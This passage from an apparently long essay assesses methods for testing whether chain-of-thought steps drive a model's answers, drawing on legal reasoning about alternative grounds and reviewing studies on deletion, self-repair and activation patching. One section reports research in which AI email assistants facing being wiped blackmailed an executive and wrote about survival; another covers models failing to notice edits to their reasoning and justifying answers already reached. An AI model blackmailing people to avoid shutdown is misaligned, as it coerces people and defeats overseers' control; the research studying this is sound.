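The sum runs over every set *S* of the other steps, |*S*| is the number of steps in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the original answer when the model sees only those steps. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the steps in *S* come before step *i*. In 2023, Leo Gao proposed using Shapley values to measure how much each part of a chain of thought contributes to the answer.

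Shapley values improve on single deletions, but they don't show how the steps work together. The next table shows three made-up sets of results with the same Shapley values.

| How the steps combine | Neither | Lateness only | Contract only | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 31 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 0.33 and 0.32 |
| The model needs both | 31 | 32 | 31 | 96 | 0.33 and 0.32 |
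| Each adds a separate share | 31 | 64 | 63 | 96 | 0.33 and 0.32 |

If either ground is enough, a user who learns that the filing date was wrong can keep the answer, but if the model needs both grounds, the same mistake leaves the answer unsupported. It is therefore better to publish the four counts alongside the Shapley values, or instead of them.

Testing every subset of steps also takes too much computation. A chain of *n* steps has 2ⁿ subsets, so ten steps give 1,024 versions and, at 100 runs each, more than 100,000 runs. Twenty steps give more than a million versions. Sampling some of the orders at random makes an estimate feasible, but many of the subsets will be disconnected fragments that the model would never have written, and its responses to them may reveal little about the original run.

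Deleting pairs of steps takes less computation when the chain is short. A chain of 20 steps has 190 pairs, but the chains of thought that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, and a chain of that length has 10,296. Deleting pairs also misses any case with three sufficient reasons, because deleting two leaves the third.

A more practical approach is to group the sentences by the ground they support and delete whole groups. If four sentences mention the late filing, the experimenter deletes all four in one version, everything about the contract in another, and both groups in a third. With the full text, that makes only four versions, however long the chain is. Someone has to judge which sentences belong together, so it is best to fix the groups before running the test.

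### Different reasons in different runs

In the builder's case, one judge gave two reasons. When a court has several judges, each can give one reason without any reason having majority support. Gageler and Lim describe an example from the High Court of Australia, *Commonwealth v Verwayen* (1990). The government wanted to defeat a negligence claim on the ground that it had been brought too late. Two judges held that the government was estopped from relying on the time limit, meaning roughly that its earlier conduct prevented it from changing its position. Two others held that it had waived its right to rely on the limit. The remaining three rejected both arguments. The government lost by four votes to three, although a majority had rejected each reason for its defeat.

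Wambaugh's test makes the opposite mistake here. If the two judges who relied on estoppel had rejected it, they would have joined the three in the minority and the government would have won. Rejecting waiver would also have reversed the result, since one of the judges who relied on it had already rejected estoppel. The test therefore makes each reason look essential to the court's decision. Yet Gageler and Lim conclude that the case has no binding ratio on either point, because neither has majority support even among the judges who did not dissent.

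Something similar can happen when a model writes new reasoning in each run. Suppose, in another invented example, that it dismisses the claim in 80 runs out of 100, in 40 of them only because of the late filing and in the other 40 only because of the missing contract. Within any one of those 80 runs, deleting the single ground may well change the answer. But "the model dismisses this claim because it is late" describes only 40 of the 100 runs. The experimenter should test the steps within each run and then count how often deleting each ground changed the answer, since pooling the runs first would hide that the model reaches the same answer for different reasons.

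### The smallest set of steps that still works

One can also look for a small set of steps that is enough, rather than for steps that the model cannot do without. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues took this approach in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026). They used five open models with up to 20 billion parameters and two collections of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. The average chain of thought had 68 to 191 steps, depending on the model and the collection.

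The researchers kept only problems that the model solved with its reasoning and failed at least four times out of five without it. A small effect on these problems therefore can't be explained by the model never having needed to reason.

A set of steps had to pass two tests. For *sufficiency*, the researchers showed the model the question and the selected steps, prompted it for an answer five times, and required at least four correct answers. *Attainability* measures how natural the selected steps are as a continuation of the question. It uses *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable and high when the text surprises it:

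attainability = 1 − (perplexity of the selected steps − perplexity of the full chain) / (perplexity of the bare answer − perplexity of the full chain)

A set of steps has an attainability of 1 if it is as predictable as the full chain and 0 if it is as surprising as an answer given with no work. If the perplexity is 2 for the full chain, 12 for the bare answer and 4 for the selected steps, attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.8, which is the lowest score the researchers accepted.

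Trying every subset was impractical, so they used a *greedy* search, which makes the choice that looks best at each point and never reconsiders it. They first estimated from the model's internal activity how strongly each step influenced the later ones, and discarded steps with little direct or indirect influence on the answer. They then tried removing the remaining steps one by one, starting with the least influential, and kept each removal only if the rest still passed both tests. No step can be removed from the final set without failing a test, but removing steps in a different order might have left a smaller set.

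The core sets contained, on average, between 18.0% and 30.8% of the steps analysed. Removing steps in random order did nearly as well, at 21.8% to 33.4%, and found smaller sets in one of the ten comparisons. This suggests that the core sets are small more because the text is redundant than because the steps to remove were well chosen. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the reasoning and ranked the steps by importance, the sets were larger, at 31.4% to 42.5%.

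These percentages refer to a shortened version of each chain. The researchers first removed any step that stated the answer or was enough by itself, and dropped the problem if the remaining steps were no longer enough. For the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this cut the number of HARP problems from 2,808 to 938. They then kept only the shortest opening stretch of the chain that passed both tests, which averaged between 34% and 64% of the chain's length.

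The shortened chains suit a study of how a model reaches its answer by a single path, but they remove much of the overdetermination. In the builder's case, each ground alone produces "Dismissed" at least 94% of the time, so the procedure would have deleted both as shortcuts, found that the model now gave that answer only 31% of the time, and discarded the example. If each ground had taken several sentences to develop, the example might have stayed in, but the opening stretch would have ended as soon as the model had finished discussing the lateness, and the analysis would never have reached the missing contract.

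If both grounds did fall within the opening stretch, the search would remove one and keep the other, and the order of removal could decide which. The core set is therefore one collection of reasons that would have been enough, and it would be a mistake to read it as a list of the model's reasons. The researchers partly guard against this mistake in their later experiments by labelling steps as removable only if the initial cut eliminated them. They give no label to steps that the greedy search removed afterwards.

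They used these labels to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. On an equal mix of core and removable steps, where guessing would be 50% accurate, the probes were at least 80% accurate. Gemini, which saw only the text, was at most 60% accurate. The probes used only the activity for the step and whatever came before it, so the information was present before the model wrote any later steps that built on that step. The 80% is slightly inflated because it is the best score each probe reached during training on the steps used to evaluate it. The results show that a person or a second model reading the text is poorly placed to judge which steps can be removed, but they don't show that the model uses the information.

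Nikankin and colleagues report the result most relevant to the inversion test in an appendix. They altered one reasoning step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or replacing its internal activity with an average taken from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model got the right answer. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps even after losing an important one.

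That explanation is well supported here. The models mostly failed these problems without reasoning, so the reasoning as a whole helped. The search also reached a point where removing any further step broke one of the two conditions, so the steps could not all be removed together. The experiment does not establish which kind of redundancy was involved. The model may have had two independent arguments, repeated a result, or been able to work out a missing line from the lines on either side. Only the first resembles alternative grounds in law.

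### The argument from a thousand routes

Redundancy can be used to defend a model whose answer survives the deletion of any one step. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, acknowledge this defence and try to rule it out for GPT-5.4 on film reviews, where deleting a step changed the answer only 0.1% of the time. They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, each sufficient, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of the routes, so necessity should be at most 1/*k*. They conclude that a necessity of 0.1% implies at least 1,000 routes, and they reject redundancy because nobody needs 1,000 independent reasons to call a film review negative.

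The conclusion gets the inequality backwards. If necessity is at most 1/*k*, then

*k* ≤ 1 / necessity

and for GPT-5.4 this gives *k* ≤ 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. The number of routes is *at most* 1,000. Two routes would satisfy the condition, as would three or ten. Basu and Chakraborty write the inequality in the correct direction themselves, one sentence before they reverse it.

There is a deeper problem with treating the share of routes disrupted as the share of answers changed. If every route is sufficient, the answer survives as long as one route does. In an ideal version of the builder's case, with two separate grounds and no randomness, deleting either step disrupts half the routes but changes none of the answers. Necessity is therefore exactly zero with only two routes, whereas Basu and Chakraborty's reasoning would require infinitely many. Their own results include a necessity of 0.0% for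 Qwen3.5-122B on film reviews.

Their figure of 1,000 would make sense if the model chose one of its *k* routes at random and could not switch when that route failed. Deleting a step from one route would then change the answer in 1/*k* of the runs, so a necessity of 0.1% would point to about 1,000 routes. But such a model would have no backup, and redundancy in this debate means having one.

The calculation also goes wrong for MiniMax-M2.5, which had a necessity of 37% on film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty infer about three routes, but their inequality allows at most 1/0.37, or 2.7. The 37% is also an average over hundreds of reviews. Some of the model's answers may have depended on a single step and others on none, so the same number of routes need not apply to them all. The inequality does work when necessity is high. A necessity of 91%, if accurate, would rule out a second sufficient route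 in most of the chains.

Basu and Chakraborty offer a more formal version that uses *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much a step reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question and all the other steps. They call a step informationally necessary if this amount is greater than zero. In the builder's case, someone who has read that nobody signed a contract already knows that the court will almost certainly dismiss the claim, so the lateness adds almost nothing. Likewise, the lack of a signed contract adds almost nothing for someone who has read about the lateness. Both steps score close to zero, so the formal version misses alternative grounds for the same reason that single deletions do.

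None of this shows that GPT-5.4 used its written steps to judge the reviews. It may well have ignored them, since it could still read the whole review after each deletion. We could learn more by treating the review and the reasoning as two grounds and testing all four combinations: both, the review alone, the reasoning alone, and neither. If the model reaches the same verdict from the review alone and from the reasoning alone, either was enough, and we can't tell from low necessity which one it used. If the model can only guess from the reasoning alone, the review must have been supplying the answer.

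Another of Basu and Chakraborty's experiments gives redundancy some support. They wrote artificial reviews, some with a single cue word and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Necessity rose from 3% with a single cue to 35% with conflicting cues for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper classes these models' reasoning as decorative on ordinary tasks.

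We would expect such a rise from redundancy, because deleting one step is more likely to change the verdict when the steps disagree than when they all support it. But the experiment does not establish redundancy as the cause. A mixed review also leaves the model less certain of its answer, which makes almost any change to the text more likely to alter that answer. Paraphrasing the steps while keeping their content would show how much of the rise comes from this uncertainty.

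## When the model restores or repairs what was changed

A model that keeps writing after an edit can undo it. If the experimenter deletes "the limit is two years" from the shop case, the model may write two lines later that claimants have two years to file, and answer "No" as before. If the experimenter instead changes the step to "there is no time limit", the model may write "Wait, claims like this do have a time limit" and again answer "No". Both tests then show an effect close to zero, even though the original answer may have depended on the limit.

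Wambaugh's test avoids this problem by asking the reader to suppose that the judges accepted the reversed proposition and had it in mind when they ruled. An experimenter can put the reversed sentence into the model's reasoning but cannot make the model accept it. If the model rejects the sentence, the run does not meet Wambaugh's condition, and an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the original step did not affect the answer.

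### Counting how often an idea comes back

Macar and colleagues devised a way to measure how hard it is to remove an idea from a chain of thought:

1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and have the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is closer than a set threshold, cut the chain just before it and have the model continue again.
4. Stop when no new sentence is close enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

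The *resilience* of a sentence is the number of interventions needed before its content stops reappearing. The program measures this by counting the rounds in which the content reappears.

A step can be highly resilient even if the answer does not depend on it. The filing date in the shop case would probably be very resilient, because the model can read it in the question and will mention it whenever it compares the dates. A sentence near the end of a chain also has less text after it in which to reappear.

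The main use of resilience is to correct the measure of counterfactual importance that Bogdan and colleagues introduced. That measure discards a rerun if the sentence that immediately replaces the original means much the same, but keeps it if the idea returns ten sentences later. The corrected version, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, keeps only the reruns in which the idea never returns. Suppose that the model answers "No" in 95% of runs when it has stated the two-year limit, and that 100 reruns from just before that step turn out as follows (the figures are invented):

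| What the model writes | Runs | Runs that answer "No" |
|---|---|---|
| States the limit again at once | 80 | 76 |
| Writes something else, then states the limit later | 12 | 11 |
| Never states the limit | 8 | 4 |

The original measure uses the last two rows. "No" comes up in 15 of those 20 runs, or 75%, so the step appears to raise the probability of "No" by 0.20. The corrected measure uses only the last row, where "No" comes up in half the runs, and the apparent effect grows to 0.45. Measured by KL divergence, the step's importance rises from about 0.22 to 0.83.

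The correction leaves only eight runs, fewer than the ten or so that Bogdan and colleagues recommend. The experimenter also no longer controls which runs count, because that depends on whether the model brings the idea back. In those eight runs, the model may have started discussing the customer's rudeness, which could explain both why it never mentioned the limit and why it answered "No" less often. Selecting runs by what the model wrote afterwards reintroduces the kind of confounding that setting the text by hand avoids.

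### Stated self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to their blackmail scenario, in which an executive is about to wipe an AI email assistant. They used four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and reran the model 100 times from each sentence. Another language model classified the outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function. For example, it labelled "My primary goal is survival" as self-preservation and a decision to send the executive a threatening email as planning.

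On the original measure, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. On the corrected measure, self-preservation sentences had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, while planning sentences scored noticeably higher. Self-preservation was also the easiest content to remove in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds, whereas planning sentences were hard to remove. When the researchers also inserted self-preservation sentences into the reasoning, the rate of blackmail barely changed.

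An importance of 0.003 is very small. For a model that blackmails in half its runs, it would correspond to a shift of about four percentage points, which a single comparison of 100 runs with another 100 could not reliably detect.

The selection problem affects the two findings differently. A run counts as free of a planning sentence only if nothing resembling that plan appears anywhere in it. If the plan was to threaten the executive, such a run is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason the plan is missing. The high score for planning therefore shows that blackmail usually accompanies a written plan, but it is weaker evidence that the original planning sentence caused the blackmail. For self-preservation, runs that never mention survival might be milder in other ways too, so selection should, if anything, have exaggerated the effect. The models still blackmailed about as often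 in those runs, which makes the low score more convincing.

The models' decisions therefore probably did not depend on the declarations of self-preservation, but the prospect of being wiped may still have influenced them. After the experimenter removes "My primary goal is survival", the prompt still includes the emails about the 5 p.m. wipe and the instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. The aim of survival can also remain in the planning sentences. One of the researchers' examples of such a sentence is to threaten exposure "unless he cancels the wipe". Similarly, a judge who writes that courts must protect consumers might reach the same decision with that line removed, but still have read the contract with consumers in mind.

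Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't consider it definitive, because their method doesn't examine the models' internal activity. But they argue that if writing about self-preservation doesn't change what a model does, that is evidence against its relevance. The argument works for the written declarations but is much weaker for the motive. A more direct test would be to change the emails so that a different system was going to be wiped, and see whether the blackmail continued.

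### Correcting a wrong figure

The second way to undo an edit is to notice it and work around it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add two three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model might be able to do it with or without written steps. They produced 256 chains of thought in a fixed format based on the model's usual style. For 111 + 435, the working is 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The text then states the sum twice.

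In the first experiment, researchers changed one number and recorded the next number the model produced. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that adds the written figures should continue with 641, while one that ignores the change should write 541. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average across five steps, but only 21.1% of the time at the second addition, the one in this example.

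This seems to show that the model mostly ignored its written working, but an appendix to the paper gives a different picture. The subtotal 511 appears twice, first as the result of one addition and then as the start of the next. Kang and colleagues tried changing each copy separately and both together:

| Copy of the subtotal changed | Next number follows the edit |
|---|---|
| First only | 9.4% |
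| Second only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the two copies agreed, the model followed them every time, even though they contradicted the question. When they disagreed, it usually gave the correct figure, which Kang and colleagues think it worked out from the original numbers. The same pattern held for the final sum, which was also stated twice. The model never followed a change to the second statement alone, but followed a change to both 99.2% of the time. An experimenter who edited only one copy would have wrongly classed these figures as mostly idle.

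In the second experiment, the model could write the rest of the reasoning itself after the edit. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations by hand, and a language model labelled all 3,072:

| What the model did | Final answer | By hand | By a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | Correct | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to the end | Wrong | 3.3% | 11.7% |
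| Added a step that brought the total back | Correct | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the correct sum anyway | Correct | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Only two of the 60 hand-labelled answers changed, so a test that recorded only the answers would have shown almost no dependence on the steps. But in 44 of the 60 cases the model rejected the altered figure, which means it had processed that figure.

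Explicit correction is hard to interpret. The model may have checked the addition and found it wrong, as a careful reasoner would. Kang and colleagues point out that it may instead have already had the total and corrected the written figure because it would not lead to that total. They treat the last two rows of the table as clearer signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had.

That is convincing for the last row, where the written steps lead to a different sum from the one the model gives. It is less convincing for the row above. In the example, the model was adding 252 and 175, and the edit made the working begin with 252 + 500. The model continued with "− 325" and reached 427. But 500 − 325 is 175, so the model could have worked out the 325 from the question without knowing the total.

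The percentages are also less precise than they look. The 60 continuations came from only five addition problems, each with 12 different edits. The labelling model agreed with the human labels on 57 of the 60, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using those same examples.

### An edit can change the process under test

These results do not show how the model adds when the text has not been edited. It may normally use the written subtotal and return to the question only when something looks wrong. Text edits alone cannot settle this, because in an unedited run the subtotal and the question lead to the same number. Kang and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activity at the second addition.

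A language model processes each token through a series of layers. In the third experiment, the researchers left the text alone and changed the subtotal inside the network. They took the internal activity for a different subtotal from another run, where that subtotal was correct, and copied it into one layer at a time. When they changed any one of layers 5 to 19, the model mostly followed the altered subtotal. When they changed an earlier or later layer, it mostly produced the original result.

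Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies. A change made before that check can still lead the model to rely on something else, while a change made very late comes after the model has determined the next number. The altered value affects the result only when the change is made between those two points.

The fourth experiment tested this idea by controlling attention. The researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other addition problems, both with and without an edit. They then edited the subtotal in the original 256 problems and forced the model to use the recorded patterns:

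| Attention pattern | Next number follows the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| Recorded from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Recorded from unedited runs | 73.3% |

When given attention patterns from an ordinary run, the model followed the altered subtotal more than three times as often. In the control (middle row), patterns from edited runs produced no increase, so merely replacing the model's attention does not explain the effect.

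This suggests that the text edit changed the process it was supposed to measure. Normally, the model seems to take the subtotal largely from the text. When an edit creates a conflict, the model relies less on that part of the text and more on other sources. The 21.1% therefore describes how much the model relies on a subtotal that the rest of the text contradicts, which may be much less than it relied on the original. Similarly, if a judge notices that someone swapped a page of their notes and returns to the case file, we can't conclude that the judge never used the notes.

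In an appendix, Kang and colleagues looked for an internal signal that marks the altered number as suspect. Earlier research had identified a direction in the model's internal activity that encourages backtracking. When they subtracted this "doubt" direction, the model followed the edit 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the direction was no stronger on average in edited runs than in unedited ones, so the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

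The evidence for a change of process comes mainly from one step of one easy task. At other steps, attention from unedited runs also generally made the model follow edits more often, but at one of the last steps, recorded attention from either edited or unedited runs made it follow them less often. At the first addition, the model produced seemingly random numbers when given attention from edited runs. A small DeepSeek model followed text edits much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did. The researchers had also standardised the chains, so the model was continuing text that it had not written word for word.

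Addition also makes repair unusually easy, because the model can recompute any subtotal from the question. In Xin's box-swapping task, where models needed their written steps, the largest models almost always followed the edit. The addition experiments therefore show that an edit can make a model stop using a step it had been using, but not how often this happens.

Von Recum and colleagues found broader evidence for the visible part of the pattern, with models recovering from altered reasoning in science and logic as well as mathematics. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning. The researchers did not test whether attention shifted as it did in the addition experiments.

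### Self-repair inside networks

Researchers who remove parts of a network instead of sentences have had a similar difficulty. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated individual attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. Later layers often compensated, and for layers in the middle of the network this made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. They warn against concluding that a component is unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

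Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour when they ablated single *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer, on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

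Removing one part at a time is also a poor way to find the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 small, in which earlier research had identified eight backup heads. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one alone separated the backups from the rest with a score of 0.60, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. Deleting both grounds in the builder's case works for the same reason.

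It is tempting to picture a backup that switches on when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already present beforehand. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and weakened the main internal signal for the verdict by degrees instead of simply removing it. The contribution of another component to the verdict then followed a straight line:

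contribution = *b* + *γλ*

Here *λ* is the strength of the main signal, which ranges from 1 in the normal model, through 0 when the signal is absent, to −1 when it is reversed. The numbers *b* and *γ* are fixed for each component, except that *b* differs between true and false statements. If *b* is 1 and *γ* is −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model, which works against the verdict, and 1 when the main signal is absent, which supports it. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though it can look like a backup that switches on when the signal is removed. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded to the main signal in this way, and 52 of those worked against it.

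Ahmad and colleagues did not study written reasoning, but their result suggests a more cautious reading of the addition experiments. The model may always combine several sources by the same rule, giving the written subtotal less weight when the others disagree, rather than switching to a new process when the subtotal is altered. Kang and colleagues report some evidence for this, since the model usually gave some probability to both the original and the altered result. A text edit can't distinguish a switch from a gradual shift because it can't be applied by degrees. Either way, the effect of the edit may differ from what the step contributed to the original answer.

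### Signs that the model noticed an edit

The first few sentences after an edit are the best place to look for a repair. Von Recum and colleagues found that about 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt. The share rose sharply right after most kinds of edit, then returned to normal within about five sentences. But doubt does not always mean the model has found an error. After a correct step written by another model, one model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on.

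Reruns from the unedited text are the safest baseline for this comparison. Only about 8% of the sentences that followed paraphrased reasoning expressed doubt, so using paraphrases as the baseline would make other edits seem to provoke more doubt than they did.

Longer reasoning is another sign of repair. Inserting a false mathematical fact lengthened the reasoning of seven of the nine models by 11% to 21%. It lengthened Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's reasoning by 392%, but inserting a correct step from another model lengthened it by 404%. An increase in length is therefore informative only when compared with the effect of a harmless edit to the same model's reasoning.

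A model may also fail to mention an edit. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* In early trials without a warning that the reasoning might have been altered, the models detected changes no better than chance. With the warning, they did only modestly better, even when the researchers had removed the entire second half of the reasoning. When told that a single step had changed and asked to find it, the models located deleted or paraphrased steps less than 10% of the time, but irrelevant insertions 42.5% to 89.5% of the time.

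The model therefore seems less likely to notice a deletion than an insertion, although it can still write the missing idea again. Napa and colleagues did not test direct reversals. They cite informal experiments in which models rarely flagged edits, but did so more often when the edit contradicted the model's instructions or affected a decision. A reversed step could easily affect a decision. A model may also repair an edit without mentioning it, since GPT-OSS-20B sometimes gave the correct sum without acknowledging that its written steps led to a different answer.

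A model can question an edit and still act on it, so the questioning alone doesn't show that the edit failed. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted a false belief about which topic the user had asked for. When given a warning, the models often noticed the conflict and tried to reconcile the two topics, for example by supposing that the user had changed their mind, but they still answered on the planted topic.

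The experimenter therefore has to read the continuation and the answer together. Separate counts are useful for runs in which the deleted idea returned, runs in which the model openly rejected the edit, and runs in which it kept its answer with no visible repair. Discarding the corrected runs would create another selection problem. In the hand-labelled addition sample, it would raise the share of changed answers from 2 in 60 to 2 in 16, but neither figure measures how much the model relied on the original subtotal.

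When the altered information appears more than once, the test is worth repeating with every copy changed. If the altered reasoning conflicts with the question, the experimenter has to change the question too. In the shop case, altering the filing date in both places would remove the contradiction. The result would then show whether the answer depended on the date, but no longer whether it depended on the written step.

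## Checking the result against the model's internal activity

The inversion test can miss a step that affected the model's answer if the model corrects the edit. It can also wrongly identify a step as important, because the model may follow the false replacement even if its original answer did not depend on that step.

One remedy is to leave the text alone and change what the model has computed from it. This requires access to the model's weights, which companies publish for open models but keep private for most commercial ones.

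### Activation patching

A model's internal activity consists of *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token and passes to the next layer. In *activation patching*, an experimenter copies the activations for chosen tokens at a chosen layer from one run into another, then checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the usual version copies from a successful run into a failed one to see whether the correct output returns. For the inversion test, it is more useful to copy between two successful runs that give different answers.

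Suppose a prompt contains three made-up facts: Tavo's teacher is Brell, Brell's neighbour is Sarn, and Quim's neighbour is Osk. The model has to name the neighbour of Tavo's teacher. It writes "Step 1: Brell", then "Step 2: Sarn", and answers "Sarn". For a second run, the experimenter changes the first fact so that Tavo's teacher is Quim. The model now writes "Quim" and "Osk", and answers "Osk".

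The experimenter then runs the original prompt again until the model has written "Step 1: Brell". At one layer, the experimenter replaces the activations for "Brell" with those for "Quim" from the second run, then lets the model write the rest. Both the prompt and the text of step 1 still name Brell as the teacher. If the model answers "Osk", it must have taken the teacher's name from its internal record of step 1. If it answers "Sarn", it may have looked up the teacher again in the prompt, or the patch may have failed to transfer the name. Any other answer suggests that the patch merely disrupted the model.

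### Made-up facts and a known target

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on 250 problems that took between two and six lookups, or "hops". They used nonsense names so the model could not know the facts from training. For every step, they prepared a version of the facts in which that step leads to a different name. The original prompt also contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so they knew in advance which answer each patch should produce. They counted a step as load-bearing only if the model gave exactly that answer.

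They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B (about 4 billion parameters) and Qwen3-1.7B (about 1.7 billion). They used only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 problems for the larger model and 120 for the smaller. For comparison, they also edited the text of the same steps, let the model continue, and scored the answers the same way. The table gives the main results for Qwen3-4B.

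| What the researchers changed | What it tests | Runs that gave the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the written step, layer 8 | Whether the answer came through the step | 76.9% |
| The text of the step | The usual text edit | 88.2% |
| Activations at the fact in the prompt | Whether patching works on a fact the model needs | 83% |
| Activations at a random position | Whether any disturbance would do | 11.3% |
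| Activations at the step, after the model had answered | Whether the scoring is sound | 0% |

Another control patched in a name from an unrelated problem to test whether the model would repeat whatever name it received. It did so in 1% to 15% of cases.

In about three-quarters of the tests, the answer followed the altered activations even though the written name had not changed. This rate is far above the controls and is good evidence that Qwen3-4B usually took its answer from its written steps on these problems. The patch worked slightly better at layer 4 (78.3%) and had stopped working by layer 20 of 36, probably because information from the step had already passed to later tokens. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane base their main result on layer 8 because activations near the input represent little more than the word itself, so patching them resembles a text edit.

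Qwen3-1.7B reached the target answer in 54.8% of patches and 67.6% of text edits. Its success rate with patching fell from 68.4% on two-hop problems to 29.7% on six-hop problems, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the smaller model's steps become mere narration as problems get longer.

Another possible explanation is that the model makes errors after the patch. When the first of six steps is patched, the model has to make five correct lookups along a new route, and one error makes it miss the target. Qwen3-1.7B was unreliable at this task, failing to produce a usable run on more than half of the problems. Its text-editing score was only 9 to 19 points above its patching score at every length, so both scores were below 50% on six-hop problems. The share of answers that matched neither the original nor the target would help separate the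 two explanations. The paper reports that no more than 19% of step patches produced such answers, but gives no separate figure for the longest problems.

### Does text editing overstate dependence?

For Qwen3-4B, text editing produced the target answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did on the same steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how far answers depend on written steps, and that researchers should treat its scores as upper bounds. The published rates imply the following counts for the 851 steps that went through both tests:

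| | Patch gave the target | Patch did not |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit gave the target | 640 | 111 |
| Text edit did not | 14 | 86 |

The conclusion depends on the 111 steps where only the text edit worked. On some of them, the model may have followed a false name in the text even though its original answer did not depend on that step. On others, the patch may simply have failed.

The positive control suggests that some patches failed. A model cannot guess facts about nonsense names, so if it answered correctly, it almost certainly used the relevant fact in the prompt. An ideal patch to that fact should therefore nearly always change the answer, but the actual patch did so only 83% of the time. This 83% is better read as a measure of how well patching works. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat it as the highest rate any intervention could achieve, but their own text edits reached 88.2%.

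A patch might fail for at least two reasons. A name can take up to three tokens, and the paper acknowledges that when the old and new names differ in length, the patch covers only part of the longer one. Also, unlike a text edit, which changes the name at every layer, a patch at layer 8 leaves the layers below it unchanged, so later tokens can still attend to the original name there.

The tests also include the last step of each problem, which states the answer. Without those steps, 250 problems could supply at most 750 tests, fewer than the 851 reported. In a two-hop problem, the last step is half of the steps, and after a text edit the model can reach the target just by copying the name it has just read. This may help explain why the gap between the two tests was widest on two-hop problems (20.2 points) and narrowest on six-hop problems (6.6 points).

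The paper also states that patching a step achieves about 96% of the effect of patching the underlying fact, but its rounded figures give about 93% (76.9 divided by 83). Even the higher result at layer 4 gives only 94%. The difference is small, and the model's answer depended on most steps either way.

The experiment therefore leaves the true size of the gap uncertain. A fairer comparison would use names of equal length, patch several layers at once and leave out the last steps. The gap can also go in the opposite direction. In the addition experiments by Kang and colleagues, the model mostly followed a subtotal changed inside its middle layers but usually rejected one changed in the text, so a text-editing score is not a reliable upper bound.

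### Auditing for answers that bypass the reasoning

Another approach is to replace the activity associated with the reasoning as a whole. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, run a model on one prompt that includes reasoning and on another that does not. They copy activations from the second run into the positions of the reasoning in the first, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. If *D* is the fall from patching the reasoning and *C* is the fall from the control, their index for a layer is

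index = (*D* − *C*) / (*D* + *C*)

The index is zero if *C* exceeds *D*, or if both are tiny. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 (*D*) and the control lowers it by 1 (*C*), the index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. Bypass is one minus the index.

On 20 questions from StrategyQA, nine of the eleven models had an average index below 0.06. Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer, which is hard to reconcile with the 76.9% that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found for the same model. The difference in tasks explains part of this, because a model may have already learned the answer to a StrategyQA question but cannot have learned facts about nonsense names. The "reasoning" in the StrategyQA prompts also consisted of facts and evidence supplied with the questions, not text the model had written.

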